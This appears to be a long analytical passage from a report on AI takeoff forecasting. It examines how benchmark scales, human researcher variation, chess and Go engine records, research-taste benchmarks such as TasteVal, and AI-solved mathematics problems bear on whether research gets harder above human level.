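Raising A to a power can't produce a bend, because it changes β by the same factor everywhere, but a less regular change of scale can. Suppose a test measures A faithfully up to human level, but its questions discriminate poorly beyond that, so the score rises only as the square root of A. A forecaster would find that β jumped from 0.5 to 1.0 exactly at human level, and that r fell from 1.2 to 0.6. This would look like strong evidence that improvement gets harder past that point, even though research had become no harder than the earlier trend implied.

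Measuring φ on the same test would reveal the mistake, because φ would double at the same point. But anyone who assumed φ stayed at 1 would wrongly forecast a slowdown.

The choice of score can also hide a bend in the difficulty curve. If β doubled at human level, a score that rose as the square of A beyond that point would show a constant exponent throughout. A forecaster needs some independent reason to trust the vertical axis before concluding from a graph whether the curve is smooth.

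Logarithmic scales cause the most trouble in practice. Suppose S rises by one point each time A grows tenfold. If β is constant at 0.5 on the original scale, the difficulty exponent on the new scale is 1 + 1.15 × S, which is about 2.2 at S = 1 and 4.5 at S = 3. The exponent keeps rising with S even though β for A has not changed.

Erdil and colleagues offer a sensible rule for choosing a scale. Given a measure of efficiency X, then X, its logarithm or its exponential could each serve as A, and the research law fits whichever one eventually grows exponentially when effort does. But a forecaster who picks the scale because it makes past progress a straight line can't then cite that line as evidence that the exponent is constant.

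### Benchmark indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score. It assumes that the share of a benchmark's questions a model answers correctly is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model that answers 27% correctly is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that answers 88% correctly is two units above it.

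The zero of this index is arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that the same model scored 150. Percentage growth in the index therefore has no meaning, and dividing it by the growth of effort does not give r.

Differences between scores are more useful. A forecaster can treat the index as the logarithm of some quantity A, so that each extra point multiplies A by a fixed amount. Moving the zero then changes the units of A, and stretching the scale raises A to a power, but neither changes the product of the exponents around the loop. Any exponent per ECI point, including the 2026 calibration described in a later section, must be paired with a figure for how much research effort each point adds.

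The index may be stretched unevenly, which would be worse than an even stretch. It rose faster from 2024, when companies began to release models that reason step by step before answering. At about the same time, benchmark makers released many new tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. Some of the acceleration could come from these tests. The index can correct for this only if the S-shaped curve has the same form for every benchmark, which is a strong assumption.

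The evaluator METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that one update added more than all previous AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it added about 1.3 doublings. The logarithm of the time horizon follows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fairly closely, so the same history can look like steady exponential growth in time horizon and slow linear growth in ECI. Neither measure is enough to determine how hard the next improvement is.

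### Prediction error

Log-perplexity, the average error of a base model in predicting unseen text, looks like a more natural scale because it doesn't depend on a choice of test questions, although any comparison has to use the same text. But it has a floor, since even a perfect model couldn't predict every word, and nobody knows exactly how low that floor is.

Suppose the floor is 1.0, and each thousandfold rise in A halves the remaining error above it.

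| Rise in A | Error | Fall in error since last row | Shrinkage if the floor is 1.0 | Shrinkage if the forecaster assumes 1.1 | Shrinkage if the forecaster assumes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Thousandfold | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Millionfold | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Billionfold | 1.13 | 0.13 | 2.0-fold | 6.0-fold | 1.6-fold |

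Progress slows sharply when measured by raw error but is constant when measured by distance to the true floor. Estimating the floor slightly too high makes progress appear to speed up, and estimating it slightly too low makes progress appear to slow down. This distortion is mild at first but gets much worse as models approach the floor, so distance to the floor is least reliable as a measure for the most capable models.

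Researchers can avoid guessing the floor by estimating how much more computing power an older method would need to reach the same error as a new one, which expresses the gain in units of A. This works well when the older method can reach that error. For the best new models, it usually can't at any affordable scale, so researchers have to extrapolate its curve, which requires guessing the floor again. Even a perfect comparison gives the saving at only one level of performance. Erdil and colleagues note that a new method may save a larger share of the computing power on big problems than on small ones, so there may be no single A to measure.

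## Whether differences among people show the slope beyond them

We can't tell from past growth rates how much a better mind adds to research, so the nearest substitute is to compare researchers. Some achieve far more than others with the same chips and working hours, and forecasters use that gap to guess how much an AI more capable than any human would achieve.

Forecasters first estimate how much more a top researcher achieves than a median one. They then express the gap in ability between the two in standard deviations, which measure how widely a group spreads around its average. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and one in a thousand is more than 3.1 above it. Forecasters assume that each further standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor, even beyond the ability of the best person alive.

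### Repeating the same step

Forethought's simulation measures research labour in parallel copies, so Davidson has to convert a more capable researcher into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. As an illustration, Davidson supposes that a gain of one standard deviation is worth tripling the number of researchers, and that tripling them speeds up progress 1.5 times. This implies a parallelisation exponent λ of ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. Davidson then repeats the step.

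| Standard deviations above the starting researcher | Equivalent number of starting researchers | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 11 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 38 |

Davidson accepts that the middle column is unrealistic but argues that two mistakes roughly cancel. The simulation converts quality into extra copies, and it lets extra copies help without limit, which would be absurd for real copies. That leaves the last column, which depends only on the first 1.5 and on the assumption that later steps are worth as much as the first.

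A forecast also needs an estimate of how much software must improve to make an AI more capable by a given amount. Davidson's median parameters imply that using ten times as much effective compute to make researchers more capable speeds up their progress fourfold. As a check, Davidson combined a survey of laboratory researchers done for *AI 2027* with Greenblatt's estimate of the compute that separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, and got a 2.2-fold speedup.

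In the research law, if each tenfold gain in software efficiency (A) brings a fourfold speed-up, better researchers raise the growth rate in proportion to A^0.60. If the speed-up is 2.2-fold, the exponent is 0.34. With the difficulty exponent β at 0.5, progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second. Davidson took the mismatch as a possible sign of having given too much weight to quality.

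The check first came out at 1.5 because Davidson had used the wrong comparison. He had compared a real laboratory with one staffed entirely by top researchers, which would be 2.5 times as productive by the figures he used. A reader pointed out that he should have started from a laboratory staffed entirely by median researchers, since a better AI model replaces every copy at once. On the same figures, that change would make the laboratory 6.25 times as productive. The gain is smaller for a real laboratory because it already gets much of the benefit of its best people.

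### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The same method is central to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group thinks that the number of parallel workers is an unnatural unit and that better research taste would drive any explosion that software alone could produce, so it applies the method directly to taste. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the amount of experimental work that the laboratory's coders and chips can do, so doubling taste doubles the pace of progress.

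They give the median researcher a taste of 1 and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, almost the same as in Davidson's illustration. In their model, AI systems move up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles.

The forecast of what happens after AI takes over research depends heavily on this climb. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat taste as a separate skill, so METR interprets it as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of what happens afterward.

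The AI Futures Project defines one of its later milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher, as an AI twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. That puts the AI a little over nine standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.7 cubed, or about 50. In a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be at least nine standard deviations above the median, and roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived.

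In what the authors call a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. This requires taste to double more than β times for each doubling of software efficiency. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the authors, taste doubles about 0.25 times and β is about 0.32, so each doubling takes around 20% longer than the one before. Across Lifland's full range of parameters, 38% of simulations produce a taste-only singularity.

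The table below keeps Lifland's other median values and changes only the gap between median and top researchers.

| Taste of top researcher (median = 1) | Taste of superintelligent AI researcher | Doublings of taste per doubling of A | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 27 | 0.21 | 43% longer |
| 3.7 | 51 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| 5.3 | 149 | 0.32 | about the same |
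| 8.0 | 512 | 0.39 | 13% shorter |

If top researchers had slightly more than five times the median researcher's taste, the central forecast would change from a slowdown to an acceleration, so the source of the 3.7 figure matters a good deal.

### The evidence for the gap

The figure of 3.7 came from judgment, not from measuring what researchers produce. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) notes that forecasters had until then set their taste parameters by expert judgment. *AI 2027* had also used judgment to put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about three. Although the two guesses are close, the table shows that they give noticeably different forecasts.

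One reader, who had summarised the model after talking to its authors, doubted the extrapolation more than the number, and had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas fifty times better. The authors replied that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range, and that the model also includes limits on taste, which make the curve flatter than an exponential in practice.

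The curve's flattening answers the worry that the simulation lets taste grow without end, but it comes from a limit built into the simulation. Neither the steep part of the curve nor the point where it bends is based on observations of a researcher better than the best human.

For the human range itself, the authors cited a survey with twelve respondents and said to take it with a huge grain of salt. It compared the gain in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with that between the median and the top. The median response implies a ratio of 1.01 if the population is 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it is 100. A ratio of 1 means that taste rises by the same factor per standard deviation throughout the upper half of the range.

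The survey also bears on an argument that returns should get steeper above human level. The first AI to surpass everyone would find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for earlier researchers, so it would have the best of them to itself. Davidson found this interesting and suggested looking for the same effect among people. If the effect exists, the very best researcher should benefit from it more than the tenth best, and the gain per standard deviation should rise near the top.

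In a population of 100, the 90th percentile is roughly the tenth best researcher, so the survey makes nearly the comparison that Davidson proposed. The respondents' ratios of 0.95 and 1.01 show no such rise. But twelve people guessing about their colleagues can't rule it out. A laboratory's best researcher also has thousands of near-equals elsewhere, unlike the first superhuman AI.

These small departures from 1 matter at nine standard deviations, and no survey of this kind could tell a ratio of 0.95 from one of 1.01. Suppose the ratios describe a slight bend in the logarithm of taste, and the bend continues at the same rate past the top researcher. With the top researcher's taste held at 3.7, taste at nine standard deviations is about 18 for a ratio of 0.95, 45 for a straight line, and about 54 for a ratio of 1.01.

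### What a standard deviation measures

Standard deviations describe a person's place in a group, so one standard deviation is a larger difference in ability when the group's members vary widely than when they are nearly alike. The same AI could be nine standard deviations above the average of one group and four above the average of another.

Laboratories narrow the range of ability among their researchers by hiring from the top of a wider population. Suppose a laboratory hires exactly the top 1%. Measured in the wider population's standard deviations, its median researcher is 2.6 above that population's average and its best in a thousand is 4.3 above. They are 1.7 standard deviations apart, but a forecaster who treats the laboratory as a bell curve of its own will count 3.1. If the same difference in taste spans 1.7 standard deviations rather than 3.1, each one would multiply taste by 2.2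 rather than 1.5.

This would not be a problem if forecasters used the laboratory's standard deviation throughout. But the AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI systems gain taste from how quickly they had moved through the human range on various other measures. The standard deviation among people on those measures may differ from the one among researchers at a leading laboratory.

If the other groups were as varied as the wider population in the example, the correction would raise the number of doublings of taste per doubling of A from 0.25 to about 0.45. That is well above the β of 0.32, so Lifland's median case would change from slowdown to acceleration. This would happen even if the laboratory's standard deviation were only about a fifth smaller than the one on the other measures.

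Real hiring is less selective than this. Interviewers make mistakes and select for things other than taste, such as coding speed, so taste could vary among staff almost as widely as among applicants. The true correction is between zero and the figure above, and nobody has measured it. As with benchmark scores, the two halves of the calculation have to use the same scale, and here they may use different ones.

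### What else separates top researchers from median ones

A top researcher's record also reflects things other than ability. People with good records get more chips, better colleagues and first choice of problems, which improves their records further. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure of good research that didn't depend on experts' opinions. They used the rate at which a paper gathers citations, but warned that it might instead reflect the authors' access to computing power or their prestige.

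If some of the gap between people comes from resources, extrapolating it overstates what ability alone would do, because improving an AI doesn't give it more chips. If half of the 3.7-fold gap (on a log scale) came from better resources, ability would account for a factor of only 1.9, and nine standard deviations would correspond to a factor of about 7 instead of 45. Asking experts to imagine equal resources should help, but they know their colleagues mostly through track records, which also reflect resources.

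Another effect works the other way. The AI Futures Model treats a laboratory's taste as the average over its researchers, so one person in 300 with a taste of 3.7 adds only about 1% to the total. The reader who doubted the extrapolation objected that such people can set the direction for everyone else, which would make their taste worth much more. The authors agreed that the average was too simple and had meant to change it, but a faithful version would have to model how much computing power each person and each AI controls.

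Taste also consists of several skills. Mahajan and colleagues separate strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is designing experiments and reading the results, and they don't know how closely the two are related. If research output were the product of five skills, a person 30% better at each would produce 3.7 times as much. An AI that improved at all five would continue along the curve seen among people, but one that improved only at the two or three easiest to train would soon fall below it, however many standard deviations it gained on those.

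### A narrow range

All human brains share one basic design, yet the most productive people achieve several times as much as the median person. One reading is that the curve must be steep, because small differences between brains already produce large differences in output, and AI developers can make much larger changes from one model to the next.

But the steepness depends on how small the differences between people's brains are in a unit that also applies to AI, and nobody has such a unit. Standard deviations can't serve as one, for the reasons above, and counting synapses or measuring cranial volume leaves out whatever makes two brains of the same size different.

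The narrow range of human ability also hides any bend in the returns, because almost every smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Equal gains per standard deviation among people are therefore weak evidence about whether the gains stay equal at three times the distance. They do suggest that the best people aren't close to a limit, since returns would then flatten near the top. An AI one standard deviation better than the best researcher should therefore probably achieve about 1.5 times as much. That inference is much safer than the factor of 50, and it covers the period when people could still check it.

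Above the human range, research taste could improve in ways that comparisons among people wouldn't reveal. A laboratory can train an AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments and score its predictions against what happened, which is more practice than any person could get. But a commenter on the model argues that taste comes from experience with particular kinds of experiment and loses value as research moves on to new ones. If so, a faster laboratory's taste would lose value faster, and the laboratory would need new experiments just to maintain it.

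*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of undated working notes from an earlier attempt at modelling takeoff, describes a mechanism in which the returns to taste flatten on their own. Each simulated team has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments of varying value. A team with a taste of T draws T experiments at random and runs the best of them. If the logarithm of an experiment's value has a standard deviation of 1, the typical best draw has the following value relative to a typical experiment:

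| Experiments considered, T | Value of the best | Gain from the last tenfold rise in T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5-fold |
| 100 | 12 | 2.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2.1-fold |
| 10,000 | 45 | 1.8-fold |

Better judgement has diminishing returns here, and even a perfect judge can only pick the best experiment in the pool. To do better, a team would have to think of experiments that aren't in it. An exponential fitted to the first row or two would greatly overestimate the rest. Whether real research is like this depends on how much of a top researcher's advantage comes from choosing well among ideas that others also had, and how much from having ideas that others didn't.

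The notes also discuss measuring AI progress by how far systems have crossed the human range. They list one drawback, that it is "unclear what happens after you're better than the best human".

### Testing models against human judgement

Measuring research taste directly in AI systems would let forecasters see whether the slope found among people continues past the top researcher. Most tests so far treat human opinion as the correct answer, so they can't show this.

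Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts) and ranked them by how fast each gathered citations over its first fifteen months. They then showed models short summaries of two ideas at a time and asked which was the better project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when asked directly which paper would be cited more.

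Citations are an outcome, so this test isn't limited by the judgment of a panel. But citations come from other researchers, who will rarely cite an idea they don't understand or lack the resources to try. The test also includes only published papers, so it can't show whether a model recognises a bad idea. Its makers had no human scores for comparison. They were confident that these models lacked superhuman taste, but thought it "dicey" to claim that the models' taste was clearly below human level.

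Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test for Anthropic that uses researchers' preferences directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model is correct when it picks the one the researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with these answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60%, and the rest did about as well as guessing.

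Before discussion, a second researcher agreed with the first about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only revised scores given with strong confidence, and to 77% when they also dropped pairs with close scores. This is a reason to be cautious about estimating the gap between researchers by asking their peers. Experts who hardly agree on which proposal is better may not be much better at judging how many times more taste one colleague has than another. However, they can judge colleagues on years of results, which they don't have for a proposal.

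The method limits how far above the experts a model can score. Suppose two experts are equally good at picking the better proposal and their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1−p)², so 77% agreement means that p is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score about 87%, because the answer key would be wrong about 13% of the time. That is only ten points above the experts, which is about the margin of error on each model's score.

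A model could score above 87%, but only by learning to copy the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers make the same mistakes, because they trained in the same places and follow the same fashions, a perfect judge might even score below them. Dropping the pairs the researchers disagreed on made the answers more reliable, but it also removed the cases where a better judge would add the most.

Pooling opinions raises the limit somewhat. If eleven judges are each right 62% of the time, which is what 53% agreement implies, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 80% of the time. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, used journals' publication decisions as pooled opinions. On a test that sorts management research pitches into four levels of quality, eleven leading models did barely better than chance.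 Models trained further on past publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts.

In that case, AI surpassed individual judges, although the answer key still came from a human institution. Such a model can learn what good editors would collectively accept, but its training would not reward it for seeing that the editors were wrong.

A test can measure taste better than that of the best people only if it scores what happens when someone acts on the judgement. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn do this by running the experiments that models and experts choose and comparing the results. This method requires research problems whose results are quick to check. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors says it is uncertain how well taste learned on such problems carries over to problems that are hard to check.

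## Fields where AI has already passed people

Comparisons among people only reach the level of the best person, but AI has already passed that level in chess, Go, some kinds of experiment design and much of mathematics. If improvement gets harder or easier above human level, the effort needed for further gains in those fields should have changed around the time AI passed people. Checking this requires a scale that still works above human level, a record of research effort, and data from before and after AI passed people. Chess has the longest record, though its scale can mislead.

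### Elo and near-perfect play

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which the Hungarian mathematician Arpad Elo invented. Only the gap between two ratings means anything. If one player is D points above another, the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 50 points above an opponent is expected to score 57%, rising to 64% for a 100-point gap and 91% for a 400-point gap. The formula is the same for beginners and for programs far stronger than any person, so in principle a forecaster can compare progress below human level with progress above it.

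Draws in chess distort the comparison because they limit how large the gap between players can look, even if the stronger player wins every game that isn't drawn. Strong players often draw with each other, and most experts think that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

| Share of games drawn | Best possible score for the stronger player | Largest possible Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
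| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

Suppose a program draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, which puts it 35 Elo points below that opponent. If its developers halve its losses, it gains about 17 points. If they halve them again, it gains only about 9. The developers did equally well both times, but on a chart of Elo, progress would seem to be running out.

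Human chess may have gone through something similar. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was about 130 points stronger than the version before it, and anyone could study with it for free. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that the share of draws in classical chess then rose, and that in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 it was higher than in any month before the pandemic. If better preparation caused the rise, human players got stronger while the measurable gaps between them shrank.

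Engine testers often start games from deliberately unbalanced positions to get fewer draws. This widens the rating gaps between engines again, but it also makes an engine's yearly rating gain depend partly on the openings its testers chose.

### Chess engines before and after the crossing

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by about 2006 programs on ordinary computers could beat the best players. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the strongest program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was regular, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal gains, and the trend didn't bend as programs passed the champions. But the ratings reflect both better software and faster computers, and the list doesn't record research effort, so growing effort could hide a rise in β.

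Changing how much a single engine searches is a cleaner way to vary its strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that learned by playing itself. It is rated 1,658 when it plays without searching and 3,251 when it searches 100,000 positions before each move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, compared with an average of 364 for each of the four before it, if playing without search counts as searching one position.

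A much smaller copy of the engine gained 176 points from the same last tenfold increase in search, rising from 2,697 to 2,873. That is near the rating of the best human players, though the two rating scales only roughly match. So the engine near human level gained a little more from extra search than the one well above it. The difference is within the margin of error and fits the gradual flattening that draws would produce.

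The best record of software progress alone comes from Stockfish, which had already passed people when the record began. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,300 on an engine rating list, compared with a highest human rating of 2,872. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses a series in which a third party plays every development version against Stockfish 15 for 20,000 games on the same machine. Software alone added about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or roughly 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Only one change credits a language model, and it made Stockfish 0.6% faster, so the series describes human researchers improving a superhuman system.

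To turn this into an exponent, Epoch AI converted Elo gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them. The conversion matters because the increase in computing needed for a given Elo gain changes as an engine gets stronger. For the self-play engine above, a gain of 137 points was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power at the top of the range, but only about a 2.4-fold increase on average in the lower range. If Stockfish has followed the same pattern, the growth rate of its software efficiency could be rising even though it gains a steady 50 points a year.

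Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is just below the threshold of 1, but two standard errors either way give a range of 0.53 to 1.13. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against a software singularity, and gives it more weight than its estimates for other fields because the data are better.

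This estimate of r comes entirely from above the system crossing, which makes it more relevant here than its size suggests. Returns didn't collapse once the program outplayed everyone, since 13 years of human work kept producing gains. The estimate can't show whether r changed at the crossing, because nobody has a matching one for the 1980s and 1990s.

Some other software, such as programs that solve logic problems or large scheduling problems, was better than people working by hand from the start. Epoch AI's estimates of r for these programs fall on both sides of those for image recognition and Atari games, where systems were below human level for part of the measured period. There is therefore no sign that r is generally lower above human level, though such rough estimates could easily hide a modest difference.

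Like other narrow counts, Stockfish's effort figure misses ideas from outside. The engine's largest jump, which Erdil and colleagues date to 2020, came from a kind of neural network first developed for shogi (Japanese chess), and the count of Stockfish tests leaves out the work on that network.

Each test also needs more games as gains shrink. Random error falls with the square root of the number of games, so confirming a gain of one Elo point takes about four times as many games as confirming a gain of two. A count of tests leaves this out, so if the number of games per test rose over the period, true effort grew faster than the count and the true r is lower than 0.83.

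Chess is also a favourable case for continued progress because the rules are fixed, the result of a game is never in dispute, and a developer can test a new version against the old one without understanding either. Human examples and checks stopped being useful above human level, but chess programmers had little need of them. Work on computing kernels or training speed is similar, but work on whether a model gives good advice lacks these advantages, so Stockfish is a poor guide to it.

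### Go, Hex and learning without people

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, has a short record of progress on both sides of human level. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) gives a rating of 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion in October 2015, and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. A third version, which won 60 straight online games against professionals around the start of 2017, was rated 4,858. Ratings rose by about 119 points a month in the five months before the Lee match and about 112 a month in the ten months after it.

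Three ratings are too few to estimate an exponent, and DeepMind changed its hardware and didn't publish how much research effort it used. Still, if improvement had become several times harder once the program passed human level, the third rating should have been much lower.

The paper's main subject was a fourth program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and was rated 5,185. On the harder view, losing human examples to learn from is the only mechanism that starts at human level, and in Go that loss did no harm. Go shares an advantage with chess, though, because a program can check at the end of each game whether it won.

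In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied where such curves bend by training many small programs to play Hex, a board game that can't end in a draw, on boards of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 rating points, until the program played almost perfectly and its rating stopped rising. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed to reach that point by about seven.

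The Hex results suggest that returns bend at the limit of the task, and that human level matters only if it happens to be close to that limit. It was close on Jones's small boards but not in Go, where AlphaGo Zero ended more than 1,400 Elo points above the program that beat Lee Sedol. For general AI research, the distance between human level and the limit is unknown, and earlier estimates of the limit rest largely on guesswork. Jones also varied training computation, not research effort, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to find better methods.

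### AI that designs experiments better than experts

In these games, people were the researchers throughout. TasteVal instead tests whether AI can pass people as the researcher, on one part of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn had each of 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, design experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, without being told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

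The eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models, and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one H100, an Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours within 120 hours of real time. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours first, but didn't let them use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the standard.

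A model's score, or multiplier, is a ratio of computing power. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a result and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results, ignoring how long each took.

| Model | Efficiency with computing power (best expert = 1) | Final result (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
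| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The faster rate began with GPT-5.2, when models were still less than a third as efficient as the best experts. It continued as they passed the experts, somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.0. This appears to be the clearest case of an AI researcher passing human level without a change in its rate of improvement.

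But the data above expert level cover only 1.2 doublings, up to Opus 5.5. If the doubling time had lengthened from three months to six just as models passed the experts, Opus 5.5 would have a multiplier of about 1.5 instead of 2.3. A multiplier of 1.5 is within the margin of error on its score, which runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Much of that error affects all the models alike, so the trend is more certain than any one score, but a moderate slowdown could still go undetected.

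The measurement also changes at about the same place. A model that beats the best expert's final result gets credit only for how early it reached that result, so the comparison stops working for the strongest models. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the measurements back into expert units. The conversion rate between two such standards varied up to ninefold from task to task. The typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they repeated the analysis with other choices, including comparing every model directly with the experts.

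Final results have risen more steadily than efficiency, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no statistically significant break. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, efficiency rose 2.7-fold and the final result rose 13%.

The two can be consistent if results improve slowly late in a run. Suppose that doubling the computing power at that stage adds 0.1 to an expert's result. A model that is always 0.1 ahead then matches the expert's final result in half the time, and one that is always 0.2 ahead does so in a quarter of the time. If the model's result doubles every 14.6 months, its efficiency doubles every seven months when the result is 0.3 and every two months when it reaches 1. Efficiency would grow faster without any change in the underlying trend, so the break in December 2025 may come partly from the measurement scale.

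Efficiency is still the more useful measure for forecasting research effort, because it measures how much computing power a better researcher replaces. It is relevant to φ, the exponent that relates research effort to software efficiency, but doesn't measure β. TasteVal also doesn't test the system crossing, because its experiments ran on small models that fit on one chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that efficiency doubled every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. They then put the 4.6-point figure into the AI Futures Model, replacing the value of about 8 points that Daniel Kokotajlo's settings imply. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate holds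 throughout the forecast and that the kinds of taste they didn't measure improve just as fast.

That second assumption is currently doubtful. In Anthropic's test of safety proposals, the best model tried was still worse than human researchers at choosing which research to do. Models may have passed people at running a given project but not yet at choosing one.

The tasks are also easier to check than most AI research, with a clean score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. To test the effect of this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried this version. If the drops are real, messy problems cut models' taste by about half without changing how fast it grows. Models would then pass people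 on messy research a few months later than on tidy research.

The returns curve could still bend if known ideas run out. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by how new they were. Every component in them already existed in the literature, as did every component in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Nearly three quarters of their submissions combined published parts, and the rest tuned or modified them. The models passed people by searching among known ideas more efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn say that progress may slow if it comes to depend on novel ideas.

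Some cheaper gains are possible before that. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments raised its efficiency by a factor of about 1.4 and its cost by 53%, although the margin of error includes no gain. Models also have clear weaknesses that more training might remove. For example, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a small gain was noise, while the best experts measured the noise first.

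### Solved problems in mathematics

AI has passed people most dramatically in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

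At that pace, famous problems are being solved at least 65 times as fast as they were over the previous 34 years. This shows that a researcher better than people can be very productive, at least at first, but it doesn't give an exponent for the returns to research.

The number of problems AI has solved doesn't measure its ability. Suppose AI's ability grows at a constant rate, and the number of times it must double before AI can solve each of 100 problems follows a bell curve with a mean of ten and a standard deviation of three.

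| Doublings of ability | Problems solved so far | Solved since the last row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 7 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 50 | 34 |
| 13 | 84 | 34 |
| 16 | 98 | 14 |

The count rises sharply and then falls, though ability keeps growing in the same way. An observer would see an explosion at the second row and research running dry at the last. The count for any fixed list must eventually fall because the problems run out, so the fall is not evidence about whether mathematics has become harder.

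Counts also leave out research effort, which is needed to calculate returns. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems when it released results on 372 of them in October 2026. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times as high, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The success rate was about 9%, down from 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, and nobody can tell how much of the drop came from harder problems.

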